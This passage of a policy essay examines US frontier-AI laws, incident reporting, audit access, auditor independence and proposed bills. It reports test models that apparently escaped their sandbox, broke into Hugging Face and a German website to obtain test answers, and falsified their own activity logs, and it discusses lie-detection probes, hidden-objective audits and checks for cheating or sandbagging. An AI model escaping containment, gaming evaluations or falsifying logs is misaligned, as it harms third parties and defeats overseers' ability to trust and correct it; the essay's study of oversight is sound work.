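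OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework. It said the safeguards were necessary only if a model combined high cybersecurity risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. It conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and pointed to a clarification in the safety report published with the model. Its tests and internal safety advisers had found no long-range autonomy, but it acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure this and relied on substitute measures.

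The Midas Project objected that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already led the world in completing tasks on its own. It added that if the rules were unclear, OpenAI should have clarified them before the release. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the AI policy group Encode, did not find the wording ambiguous. The California attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and no enforcement action over the model appears to have become public since.

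OpenAI may have been right about what it had meant. But it wrote the rule, interpreted it and chose the tests that decided whether it applied, and it published the clarification together with the model that the clarification exempted. Courts often read an ambiguous contract against the party that drafted it. A legislature could apply the same principle to frameworks, or recognize a clarification only if the company publishes it before the release it affects. SB 53 does neither, and it lets a company publish a change to its framework up to 30 days after making it.

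The duty also gives a cautious company a reason to promise less, because it can only break commitments it has made. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* cites a 2026 assessment by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, which found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause development near certain danger thresholds. Competition may explain this better than the law does. SB 53 would not prevent such changes if the companies published and justified them. New York's requirement for detail makes a vague framework harder to defend but does not set a minimum level of safety.

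### The Hugging Face incident

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets, disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later OpenAI revealed that its own models were responsible. It had been testing the hacking ability of two models, one unreleased, in a closed environment. The models left that environment and attacked Hugging Face to get the answers to the test, apparently without being instructed to.

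Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, compared these events with the shared definition of a critical safety incident. Only SB 53 was in force at the time. Nobody had died or been hurt, and the damage was nowhere near $1 billion, which left only the clause on deception. Each of its conditions was open to dispute:

- **Deception of the developer.** The models had cheated on OpenAI's test, but they might simply have used every means available. The public accounts in July did not show whether they had tried to hide what they did.
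- **Outside an evaluation designed to elicit the behaviour.** This was arguably satisfied, because OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking inside a closed environment, not an attack on a real company.
- **Materially higher catastrophic risk.** This was the hardest to satisfy. The harm was limited, and almost any improvement in a model's abilities raises the risk somewhat.

Arnold and Llerena concluded that SB 53 arguably did not require a report. The law excludes an evaluation only when it is designed to produce the deception itself, so KQED overstated the exclusion when it reported that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running.

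California's officials agreed that OpenAI had no duty to report. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the incident "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. In late August METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety research organisation, reported after an investigation that the agents had falsified parts of their own activity logs. This makes deception much easier to establish than when Snow spoke, but the state would still have to show the increase in catastrophic risk.

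A spokesperson for the office told Mission Local that the law was never meant to cover every security breach at an AI company. That limit is reasonable, because an office that receives a report of every minor breach will struggle to notice the serious ones. But this incident involved both AI-enabled hacking and loss of control, which the legislature's findings at the start of SB 53 list among the dangers that justified the law.

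State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both California bills, believes the vetoed SB 1047 would have covered it. OpenAI, whose leaders opposed SB 1047, has since asked California to strengthen SB 53.

The weeks after the disclosure were a small test of voluntary openness. Anthropic and Meta revealed similar incidents within days, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, much as the unraveling argument would predict. But in September Reuters linked OpenAI to an undisclosed incident in May, in which agents had hijacked a German website. OpenAI also limited the scope of the outside investigation. The investigators covered only 18 days, although the company had noticed irregular activity as early as May, and they agreed not to examine how well its safeguards and response had worked. The public therefore learned a good deal about how the models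 behaved but much less about what the company knew and when it knew it.

### Writing a better trigger

Arnold and Llerena mainly criticize the definition for reversing the proper order. Current laws require a company to report only if it already knows, or has reason to believe, that a model deceived it or that catastrophic risk has risen. The company may need a long investigation to establish either, and a report should help officials find out whether either has happened.

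They would require reports of stolen weights and loss of control even when nobody has been hurt. They would also require reports of other events that should change an informed outsider's view of the risks, such as unexpected behaviour, advanced ability in a dangerous field like biology, or failed safeguards. They want agencies to have the power to change the list of reportable events and investigate serious ones, since nobody can predict every question in advance.

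The summer's incidents suggest a simpler test. A law could require a report whenever a developer has reason to believe that its model entered another organisation's computer system without permission. That would have covered the attack on Hugging Face and the hijacked German website without anyone having to decide what counts as deception. It would not cover a model that escaped its restrictions but stayed inside the developer's own network, so the law would also need a rule for loss of control. Drafters should check any definition against known incidents before it becomes law.

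A wider reporting trigger means more reports, and companies can fairly object to writing long ones during an emergency. Arnold and Llerena suggest a short notice at first and a full account once the company has dealt with the danger. For less urgent matters, they favour regular reports on unreleased models, which companies could prepare without the pressure of a launch. Confidentiality rules would protect trade secrets. Companies that volunteer details currently attract more scrutiny than those that stay silent, and letting them submit anonymised or combined reports would reduce that disadvantage.

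They also warn against tying a reporting duty to risk assessments without setting a minimum standard for those assessments, because a company could then report less by assessing less. The states' duty to summarise assessments of risks from internal use is vulnerable to this. Each law requires a large developer to describe how it assesses those risks, but none specifies how thorough the assessment must be.

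### "Trust but verify" and its critics

SB 53 grew out of *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which recommended principles based on "trust but verify". Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) give the fullest defence of that approach in *Trust but Verify*, written for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. They argue that if governments act too early, they may entrench rules that do not work, and if they wait, they may leave people exposed to serious harm. Disclosure laws help with this dilemma, in their view, because they produce the evidence that later rules will need. Companies have most of the technical expertise, so lawmakers trust them to design their own safeguards and publish their reasons, and government bodies check the claims.

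This is a good argument for starting with disclosure, especially in a field that changes within months. A detailed safety standard written in 2024 would probably have included little about agents that attack outside companies during tests. Singer and colleagues also concede that SB 53 should not be the final step and that California must ensure it receives enough information about serious incidents. The report discloses that several contributors have since moved to organisations with a stake in these rules. One author now works at Anthropic, another works at the California office that receives incident reports, and an adviser works at OpenAI.

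Meehan (2023), in *Transparency Won't Be Enough for AI Accountability*, made the opposing case before any of these laws existed. Disclosure rules for food, cars and financial products have often relied on the public to read the information and punish bad companies. But people may not know what to look for, companies can bury the important parts in long documents, and large firms can afford the paperwork more easily than smaller rivals. Meehan proposed a funded agency that would arrange independent audits and could impose substantial penalties on companies and their leaders.

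The record since January 2026 is short, but it supports Meehan more than the Carnegie defence. SB 53 turned OpenAI's framework from a voluntary promise into a legal obligation, which gave the Midas Project grounds for a complaint. It also outlawed materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk. But the public learned of the Hugging Face attack from the victim and then from OpenAI, and the reporting duty played no part. At the August hearing Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy and consumer protection committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

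As her remark suggests, the "verify" half is weak. The Office of Emergency Services reviews the incident reports it receives, but not those a company decides it need not send. SB 53 also does not require anyone outside the company to check whether it follows its framework. In Burnat and Davidson's model, a vendor in that position does the visible paperwork and little more. Of the three laws, only the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires an outside check, through annual independent audits from 2028.

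## Getting auditors the access they need

How much Illinois's annual audits reveal will depend on how much access developers give the auditors. An auditor who can only send questions to a model and read its answers can justify very different conclusions about it than one who works inside the company with its records and staff.

### What each kind of access can establish

Later work on access builds on *Black-Box Access Is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), in which Casper, Ezell and colleagues argued that black-box testing misses failures and makes it hard to explain the ones it finds. With black-box access, an auditor sends inputs to a model and sees only the outputs. White-box access adds the model's internals, including its weights and the intermediate numbers it computes on the way to an answer. An auditor with white-box access can search for failures more efficiently, study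 their causes, and retrain the model to see whether a safeguard merely hides a dangerous ability. Casper and colleagues also wanted auditors to have "outside-the-box" access to things such as training data, documentation and the results of the company's own tests.

| Access | A claim the auditor can verify | A claim the auditor cannot verify |
|---|---|---|
| Querying the model | Its average scores for two groups of job applicants differ by less than a stated amount | The answers really came from the model under audit |
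| Inspecting its internals | A particular kind of retraining does not bring back an ability that the developer says it removed | The company is not using a more capable model internally |
| Seeing documents, staff, training records and internal use | A published summary of the company's tests matches the underlying results | The company has handed over every relevant record |

Auditors who query a model need only one harmful answer to show that it can produce one, but even a thousand harmless answers don't rule out harmful behavior in situations nobody tested. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) describes an auditing game in which teams had to find a language model's hidden objective. A team with the weights and training data found it, but a team that could only query the model did not.

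A developer can also show auditors the model's written reasoning, which reveals more than its answers but less than its internals. METR had this access when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2025), an AI review of the reasoning found many cases of cheating and helped METR conclude that the model was probably not underperforming on purpose. METR also used OpenAI's answers to an "assurance checklist" to gain confidence that these results were not misleading, so part of its confidence depended on the company's word.

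An auditor with access to a company's documents can check the company's argument. METR (2026) reviewed part of Anthropic's February risk report, which argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research. Anthropic had cited a survey of how its staff used the model. METR found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one in its summary of the survey, and that the survey was too small and its questions too coarse to show much. METR would probably have rejected the conclusion on the report's evidence alone, but accepted it because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model.

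A company can grant one kind of access and refuse another. Goyal and colleagues report that after OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, three outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices working on seven questions agreed in advance. The researchers could not query the main model involved, so they could not test their explanation by running the model again.

### When more queries can replace access

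Companies and auditors often argue about how much access an audit needs, and Goyal and colleagues tried to measure it. They trained a small neural network, called a probe, to act as the auditor. They varied how much of the model's internals the probe could access, how many queries it could use, and its size, which represented the auditor's computing power.

In one task, the probe had to estimate the gap between a model's average predictions for two groups. Goyal and colleagues trained 1,650 small classifiers, models that sort cases into two categories, with gaps of different sizes. Access to the internals reduced the average error by only 0.01 to 0.03, while more queries reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10 once the probe was moderately large. This makes sense because the gap is calculated from the model's outputs, which the auditor can already see.

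Access mattered much more when the developer might cheat. In the second task, a dishonest developer answered some queries with the model's response to a different input. Goyal and colleagues scored the probe by AUROC, the chance that it gives a random manipulated response a higher suspicion score than a random honest one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect detection.

A probe given only the final predictions scored about 0.5, however many queries it had. Access to the raw number behind each prediction added 0.08 on average. A neural network computes its answer in a series of layers. Access to the hidden layer nearest the output added another 0.06, and access to the one nearest the input added 0.05. With all of this access, the average score was still about 0.7.

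The last task was to detect lies by four language models with 24 billion to 72 billion parameters. The probe scored 0.90 on average when given 3,000 transcripts but no hidden layers. With one hidden layer, it scored 0.92 from 100 transcripts and 0.98 from 3,000. Each further layer added 0.01 or less.

The probes were much worse at recognising kinds of lie they had not been trained on. With the most data and full access, their average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67. For one kind, in which a model's answer differed from the one it gave under neutral conditions, the probes for two of the models did no better than guessing. An auditor who has trained a lie detector on one kind of deception should not use it to tell the public that a model is honest.

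These results can inform negotiations over access. An auditor checking a hiring tool for bias can accept less access in return for many more queries, but one who suspects the company of doctoring the answers should refuse that exchange. The figures are still a poor guide to how much access a particular law should require, because the classifiers were tiny and artificial, the lies came from a research benchmark, and a better auditing method might achieve more with the same resources.

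### Four levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which classify audits by how much the auditor still has to take on trust.

| Level | What the auditor takes on trust | Status |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Much of the information the company supplies; the findings mainly concern one system | The best current practice, and their recommended baseline for frontier AI |
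| AAL-2 | Fewer of the company's statements, because the auditor sees more non-public information and examines the whole company | Their near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
| AAL-3 | Less again, though the auditor still cannot fully exclude a serious deception | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Nothing that would let the company hide a significant deception | Not yet feasible |

Brundage and colleagues think the top two levels need technology and organisations that don't exist yet. To rule out deception, an auditor needs evidence the company could not have forged. It would have to establish, for example, that the model it tested is the one in use, the logs are complete, and the company is not training another model on computers the auditor doesn't know about. Most of that evidence now comes from systems the company controls. Even an honest company may be unable to vouch for its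 records, since the agents in the Hugging Face incident falsified parts of their own activity logs.

They recommend funding research into these problems and running early trials with the leading companies. Many of them work for organisations that evaluate AI, including METR and Apollo Research, and so stand to benefit from more auditing. But they don't exaggerate what their field can do, since they say the best audits of early 2026 reached only the lowest level.

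### Illinois's access clause

Illinois's SB 315 gives auditors a legal right to access. The developer must provide unredacted versions of its documents and the material reasonably necessary for the audit, but it may set security protocols for handling them. The auditor must report on whether the developer has substantially complied with its framework. A reluctant company could interpret each of these terms narrowly.

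A company could dispute what is reasonably necessary for an audit. If its framework barely mentions the use of models inside the company, it could argue that an auditor checking compliance with the framework doesn't need records of that use. It could also offer a summary and insist that the originals would add nothing, although summaries can be wrong, as Anthropic's summary of its survey was. Lawmakers could make both arguments harder by presuming that the auditor needs whatever it requests unless the company explains in writing why the auditor doesn't need it.

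The right to unredacted versions should also cover the evidence behind each claim, because important evidence may never have been in the document. Anthropic's February report contained no specific redactions that the company wanted METR to comment on. But it relied heavily on internal test suites, monitoring for signs of acceleration and the staff survey, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. An auditor entitled only to the full text of that report would have learned little.

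Security protocols let the company control how the audit is carried out. It could let one person read paper copies for an afternoon, forbid notes, or ban the software the auditor needs to analyse data, and justify all of this as security. A fair limit would be to make the rules for auditors no stricter than those for the company's own staff when they handle the same material.

An auditor and a company could easily disagree about how serious a lapse must be to rule out "substantial compliance." The company also wrote the framework, so the auditor may have to judge compliance with a sentence that has two plausible meanings, as in OpenAI's dispute with the Midas Project. Ajeya Cotra of METR, giving a personal view in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), thinks companies' claims about the risk of losing control of AI are too general for anyone to verify or disprove cleanly. She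 thinks investigators should produce new evidence about the risk instead of concentrating on those claims. An Illinois auditor could do a little of this by listing every departure from the framework, with the reasons for treating it as minor, and every promise too vague to check.

### METR's assessment at Anthropic

METR's November 2026 assessment of how much AI had sped up research at Anthropic went well beyond an ordinary model test. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on it from 12 August to 29 October and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, which METR used mostly to analyse data.

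Anthropic gave METR measurements from several stages of training, figures for the computing power used in each area, and benchmark scores for unreleased models. It also shared its own estimates of the speed-up and forecasts for a future model, according to a METR passage quoted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the access exceeded METR's expectations, although Anthropic could decline individual requests. METR neither asked for nor received a chance to try the unreleased models itself.

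It learned when each model became available to most of Anthropic's employees. This was useful because someone who follows only public launches will not know about a model that the company uses in its research but never releases.

Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised by a speedup closer to 1.3 or 3 times. The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks into one score. That score had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration but called this substantially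 uncertain.

METR could also compare the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic described a significant speed-up from AI, but one below a factor of two. Brinsa reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that the overall speed-up might plausibly have passed a factor of two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. The public wording was defensible, but it sounded more definite than the private version, and only someone who had read both could tell.

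Anthropic's redactions removed most of the key evidence. Mowshowitz notes that they also removed METR's analysis of bottlenecks that might slow further acceleration. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He defended them by saying the details were commercially sensitive and could show competitors how to speed up.

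Readers can still rely on much of the assessment. METR had sole control of its methods and conclusions, and it published the benchmark analysis along with the alternatives that gave lower figures. It also included a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers can tell which conclusions depend on hidden material.

Readers cannot check how METR interpreted the evidence that was not made public. METR writes that much of it had several plausible interpretations and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain, so another expert might have reached a different conclusion. The estimate that AI caused 80% of the acceleration deserves particular caution because it is a subjective judgement based partly on this evidence. METR conceded that readers had to depend on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

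Cotra had argued in September that outsiders will generally have to trust an evaluator not to lie, but should not have to trust its judgement on difficult scientific questions. If evaluators publish their evidence and methods, other scientists can tell which evaluators are competent, and companies find it harder to get away with choosing a friendly one. Those scientists also have less to gain from moving quickly than the companies' employees do.

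METR recorded Anthropic's reason for the redactions without endorsing it. The journalist Kelsey Piper has suggested that Congress subpoena Anthropic. Mowshowitz agrees, although he would accept the redactions if the alternative were no report. A congressional committee could read the full version in confidence and say whether the redactions went too far.

### Protecting secrets during an audit

Companies have some reason to worry about what happens to material after an auditor receives it. METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents of its own. In March attackers stole a key for using public AI models and ran up a large bill. In May attackers tried to reach internal data through an entry point that METR had exposed by mistake, but failed. METR believes that nobody obtained sensitive information in either incident, but it treated both as near-misses and spent more on security.

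The simplest way to protect sensitive material is to keep it at the company. Brundage and colleagues suggest that a few members of the audit team could read the most sensitive items on site, under a strict confidentiality agreement. At least one of them needs the expertise to interpret the material, because the rest of the team cannot check it. Auditors can also inspect a model's internals on the developer's machines.

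Anthropic now has an arrangement of this kind with METR. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team was receiving "employee-like access". Anthropic said it could not publish everything relevant to its safety work, so it would let evaluators see the information and publish their evidence and conclusions. According to a Japanese news report (Akinai, 2026), the team's six members can use internal tools almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk assessors, on company hardware and in company offices. Using the company's hardware and offices lets Anthropic control copies without restricting what the auditors read.

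For information too sensitive even for this, Brundage and colleagues propose that an AI system analyse or summarise it and show the auditor only the result. The auditor would then have to trust the system and whoever set it up, so this is a poor choice when the company is under suspicion.

Before the work starts, the auditor should also secure the right to tell readers about any redactions and whether they affect the conclusions. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) opens with a good example of such a disclosure. The three METR researchers explain that they based their review solely on Anthropic's internal report, and that Anthropic could redact the review or veto its publication. Anthropic made no redactions, and the researchers changed none of their conclusions after hearing its comments.

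The veto was a serious weakness in those terms, even though Anthropic did not use it. Readers can see when part of a review has been redacted, but if a company vetoes the entire review, the public may never learn that the review existed. According to Akinai, Anthropic has no veto over the risk analyses that METR publishes under the new arrangement.

An auditor can judge a company's redactions only if it sees both the redacted and unredacted versions of a document. Anthropic gave METR both versions of its drafts for METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). In March 2026, METR (2026) discussed the redactions in the public version of a later sabotage report after reading the unredacted version. Brundage and colleagues also propose two versions of the auditor's report, with the full one going to the company's board and executives, and in some cases to regulators,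 and a summary or redacted copy going to the public.

### Signs of an audit in name only

Some warning signs are visible in the published report, even to a reader who has no access to the company:

- The auditor does not list what it requested and failed to get. Without that list, readers cannot tell a thorough audit from a restricted one.
- The company fixed the questions, and the report does not mention this. The researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack worked under tight limits, but readers know what the limits were.
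- The auditor only confirmed results from tests that the company had chosen. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be free to define their own measures and to widen the audit when they find a problem.
- The auditor tested one model but vouches for the whole company. Harm can also come from weak security, poor management or a model that the company uses only internally.
- The report has no expiry conditions. A change to the model or the software around it can make a finding misleading within days or weeks, so the auditor should state which changes would invalidate it.
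- The report does not say whether the company could edit or veto it.

A favourable conclusion is not in itself a warning sign. In May, METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, but it also published its reasons for thinking the company had failed to show this.

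## Choosing and paying auditors so that they stay independent

An auditor with full access to a company still has a reason to be lenient if the company chose it, pays its fee and can replace it next year. Most private auditing works this way. Companies hire the firms that check their accounts and rate their debt, and a firm known for leniency may find clients more easily than a strict one.

### The Gujarat experiment

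The best evidence on this conflict of interest comes from factories in Gujarat, in western India. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues report a two-year experiment they ran with the state's pollution regulator.

Since 1996 the state's High Court had required heavily polluting plants to hire a certified auditor. The auditor visited three times a year, measured pollutants in the plant's wastewater and chimney gases, and sent a report to the plant and the regulator. The court had tried to prevent collusion by making audit teams renew their certificates every two years and barring firms from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row. Auditors who filed false reports could also lose their certificates.

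These safeguards failed. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type of plant in the study, cost about 40,000, so many auditors cannot have taken all the required measurements. The regulator thought the reports were too unreliable to use and barely reviewed them. Because the regulator did not follow up on the audits, factory owners then sued to abolish them, but lost.

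The experiment covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. The researchers randomly chose about half of them for a reformed audit, which differed from the old one in four ways:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant could not choose another.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to do the work properly.
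- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditor's readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. These visits were the back-checks.
- In the second year, the more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

The other plants kept hiring their own auditors. Near the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at a sample of these plants without telling the auditors, so the researchers could compare reported and true pollution under both systems.

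Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit for airborne particles, but in the back-checks 59% of readings were over it. Auditors tended to report figures just below the limit, which made a plant look compliant without attracting attention.

| | Plants that hired their own auditor | Plants with reformed audits |
|---|---|---|
| Excess of compliant readings in audits over back-checks, all pollutants | 29 percentage points | 5 percentage points |
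| Particle readings at 75–100% of the limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
| Particle readings at 75–100% of the limit, according to back-checks | 19% | 14% |

The reform therefore removed about 80% of the false reports of compliance without replacing the auditors. In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once, and comparisons within the same firm still showed higher reported pollution at the plants under the new rules.

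Pollution also fell at the plants with reformed audits. A survey about six months after the last audit visits found that it was, on average, 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the others. Most of the fall came from the dirtiest plants, which had the most to lose from an honest report because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit. In the year before the study, the regulator had cut off the utilities of about one plant in ten.

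Every reformed plant received the whole package, so the experiment cannot show how much each change contributed. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on one another. A plant can bribe even a well-paid auditor if nobody checks the readings. Back-checks do little if auditors still need a lenient reputation to win the next contract. Random assignment fails if the fee does not cover the cost of the measurements.

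### What carries over to AI

Gujarat had certification, term limits and the threat of decertification before the experiment began, and its auditors still invented results. A licensing scheme for AI auditors that relies on those features alone would probably have the same weakness. Picking auditors with a good reputation is not enough either, since the firms that worked under both systems reported differently when their incentives changed. A very low fee is also a warning sign, because a developer that pays far less than an audit costs is probably not getting a full one.

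Back-checks are harder to copy because two competent AI evaluators can study the same evidence and honestly disagree, as METR's researchers partly did about the speed-up at Anthropic. Two teams measuring the same chimney with standard instruments should get similar readings, and the law sets the limit. If a government paid AI evaluators to agree with a second team, it might teach them to report whatever they expected the second team to say. Back-checks would work better for the parts of an audit that someone can repeat exactly, such as rerunning a sample of tests or recalculating a summary from the original data. A recalculation of this kind exposed Anthropic's mistake in summarising its staff survey.

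Auditors can also depend on a developer for access as well as payment. METR took no money for its assessment at Anthropic, but the company could decline its requests for information. An evaluator that needs a developer's cooperation for future work has a reason to stay on good terms with the developer, even if the evaluator is unpaid. Rules on independence for AI auditors should therefore protect their access to information as well as their fees.

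Duflo and colleagues warn that their findings may not apply to other sectors. The result on pollution depended on a regulator that punished violations, and a truthful audit of an AI company may change little if nobody can act on it. The researchers also raised the money for the central fund themselves, so the study does not show that a government would maintain one for years.

### Enron and the audit of auditors

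Accountancy provides a second, weaker line of evidence. Enron, an American energy company, went bankrupt in December 2001 after hiding large debts. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had approved the accounts. In 2000 Andersen earned $25 million from auditing Enron and $27 million from other work for the company, so a strict audit could have cost Andersen much more than the audit fee. A single scandal cannot show how far the fees affected Andersen's judgement, but Congress thought the risk serious enough to change the law.

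The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a nonprofit corporation that decides which firms may audit public companies, and investigates and fines those firms. The Act also restricted which other services auditors may sell to the companies they audit. Three former heads of the US securities regulator asked Congress to make companies change auditors regularly, but Congress did not do so. Companies still choose and pay their auditors. Duflo and colleagues wrote in 2013 that they knew of no enacted reform, in any industry, that had fundamentally changed the incentives of third-party auditors.

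The PCAOB oversees auditors, but it leaves in place the conflict of interest created when companies choose and pay their own auditors. Current proposals for AI differ mainly in how much of that conflict they remove.

### Letting the developer hire any qualified auditor

The least intrusive proposal requires an audit but lets the developer choose the auditor. The House *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill by Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, dated 22 July, contains one version. The bill will lapse unless Congress passes it before a new Congress begins on 3 January 2027.

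It would divide the companies that train frontier models into three tiers, measured over the previous 36 months:

| Tier | Revenue | Spending on AI development | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Any | Any | None |
| Large | Over $50 million | At least $1 billion | Annual compliance audit |
| Very large | Over $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Compliance audit, and ongoing assessment by a licensed IVO |

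For the compliance audit, a large developer hires a third party with proven competence to decide whether the developer has substantially complied with its own frontier AI framework. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the result. The terms of access closely resemble those in Illinois.

A flat fee does not remove the conflict, however. If the developer can drop a strict auditor next year, the audit's result still affects the auditor's future income. The bill bans the auditing organisation from having financial interests, but for individual staff it only requires the report to disclose conflicts, which might include shares in the developer.

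The government may not see everything the auditor wrote. One clause gives officials a redacted copy of the report, but another requires the developer to send an unredacted copy of anything it publishes with redactions to the Under Secretary, the Commerce Department official who would run the scheme. Congress should resolve the contradiction in favour of the second clause.

A government can tighten this arrangement by keeping a register of auditors. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405* (2025) analyses a bill that would have made AI auditors enrol with a state agency and meet minimum standards. Registration lets the state exclude bad auditors, but the developer still chooses among the rest.

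### Making the developer hire a licensed verifier

*Regulatory Markets* (2023), by the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, develops a more ambitious idea. Under this plan, a government decides what outcomes it wants, licenses private organisations to achieve them, and requires AI companies to buy regulation from one of these organisations. The private regulators compete to find better methods, and the government revokes the licence of any whose clients miss the targets. The plan addresses the difficulty governments have in hiring people who understand advanced AI and in updating technical rules as quickly as the technology changes. But private regulators could also compete by being lenient, as Gujarat's auditors did, so the plan depends on the government catching those that do.

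California has adopted part of this idea. According to the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), Governor Newsom signed legislation in September that creates a system for certifying IVOs and sets standards of independence, transparency and integrity for AI auditors.

The FRONTIER Act contains a more detailed scheme for very large developers. To be licensed as an IVO, an organisation would have to show that it is independent of the AI industry and submit a plan describing its tests, its staff's qualifications and how it would keep its methods up to date. Unlike a compliance auditor, an IVO would judge whether the developer's safeguards are adequate, so it could reject a weak framework that the developer had followed perfectly. The bill defines adequate safeguards as those that make a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, a loose standard that leaves plenty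 of room for a generous verdict.

An IVO would have a right to "timely access upon request" to unredacted records, staff and systems, including those involved in the developer's internal use of its models. The developer could impose security rules only if they were narrowly tailored to protecting secrets, and the IVO would have to report any serious limit on its work.

The assessment would then follow a fixed timetable:

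1. At least every six months, the IVO sends its full report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, so the developer cannot soften it first.
2. The developer has 14 days to explain how it will fix any problems.
3. Within another seven days, the IVO gives a signed opinion on whether those plans are adequate.
4. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer publishes a redacted copy and sends the government its response.

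If the IVO later learns that a favourable finding no longer holds, it must say so within seven days. If it decides that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter within 72 hours to the Secretary of Commerce, who could respond with an emergency order.

The House bill would also provide an outside check on redactions, which California and New York lack. Federal officials, and state attorneys general who join the scheme, could ask the Under Secretary to compare the public and full versions of an IVO's report and rule on the redactions within 30 days.

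Several provisions discourage leniency. The Under Secretary could order a new assessment at any time to reproduce an earlier finding, which is the closest thing in the bill to a Gujarat back-check. An IVO would lose its licence if the models it had verified turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless it had identified the problem and recommended a sufficient remedy that the developer failed to carry out. This exception gives IVOs a good reason to report problems in writing. Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), would report every year on the number of IVOs, their capacity and any threats to their independence. But the GAO would study the market as a whole rather than investigate individual firms, as the PCAOB does.

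The developer would still choose and pay its IVO. The bill's section on IVOs does not stop the developer from replacing its IVO after a harsh report, although the Under Secretary could probably restrict this by regulation. It is unclear how an organisation can be independent of the AI industry if all its income comes from AI developers. The bill leaves that question to later rules on conflicts of interest and funding.

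The bill would also protect IVOs from nearly all lawsuits over a catastrophe involving a model they had assessed. An injured person, or the family of someone killed, would have to prove wilful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence. This protection has a sensible purpose, since few organisations would inspect a model if a mistake could make them liable for a billion dollars. But it also removes one of the main reasons for an auditor to be careful. The threat of losing a licence is a weak substitute if catastrophes are rare and a lenient IVO can operate for years before anyone finds out. An insurer, by contrast, loses its own money when it misjudges a risk.

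Another weakness is that the duty begins no earlier than a year after the government first licenses an IVO that has room for a client. If licensing is slow or nobody qualifies, the largest developers have no duty to hire an IVO.

### Having the state assign the evaluators

California is considering a bill that would take the choice of auditor away from the developer. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the committee chair who had questioned compliance with SB 53, introduced the AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement (ASSURE) Act, or AB 1, on 7 December 2026. The bill would amend and rename SB 53, and both houses still have to pass it.

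*ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026), Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's summary of the bill, describes how the state would assign embedded evaluators to large frontier developers. The bill defines these as developers that spend more than $100 million a year on frontier AI research and development. SB 53, the current law, uses revenue instead, so a well-funded company with few sales could escape that law's main duties but still be subject to the bill's.

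The other changes would give the evaluators more to examine:

- Developers would have to assess a model for catastrophic risk before using it internally as well as before releasing it.
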